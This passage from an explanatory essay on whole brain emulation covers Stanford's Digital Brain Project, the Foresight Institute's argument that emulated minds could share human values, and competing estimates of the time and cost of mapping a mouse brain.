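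Other neuroscientists are now borrowing methods from AI. In November 2026 researchers at Stanford presented the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which aims to build a predictive model of the human brain. Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* (2026), a Slovenian report, describes a model that would learn from recordings of brain activity much as language models learn from text. The researchers plan to spend five years recording brains during perception, memory, language, movement and decision-making, so that doctors could eventually test treatments on the model without risk to patients. They do not present it as a route to general intelligence, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) still reported doubts about whether it would be useful or feasible.

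Some supporters of brain emulation connect it with AI for a different reason. Foresight Institute argued in its report on the *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) that emulation could produce software intelligence that shares human values because it comes directly from human brains. On this view, emulation doesn't have to be the quickest route to general intelligence, but it would have to arrive in time to make a difference.

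Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes how its writer, who spent a year on a 175-page report about emulation, began with a similar hope but has become less certain of it because AI is developing so fast. It predicts that a human brain will run on a computer "likely in the next few decades", and estimates that new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, had estimated that the same job would take up to 17 years and that correcting the computer's tracing of neurons alone would cost $7–21 billion. The new estimate has a price, a duration and a result that anyone could check, but the five-year period, like Markram's second deadline, starts only when somebody provides the money.
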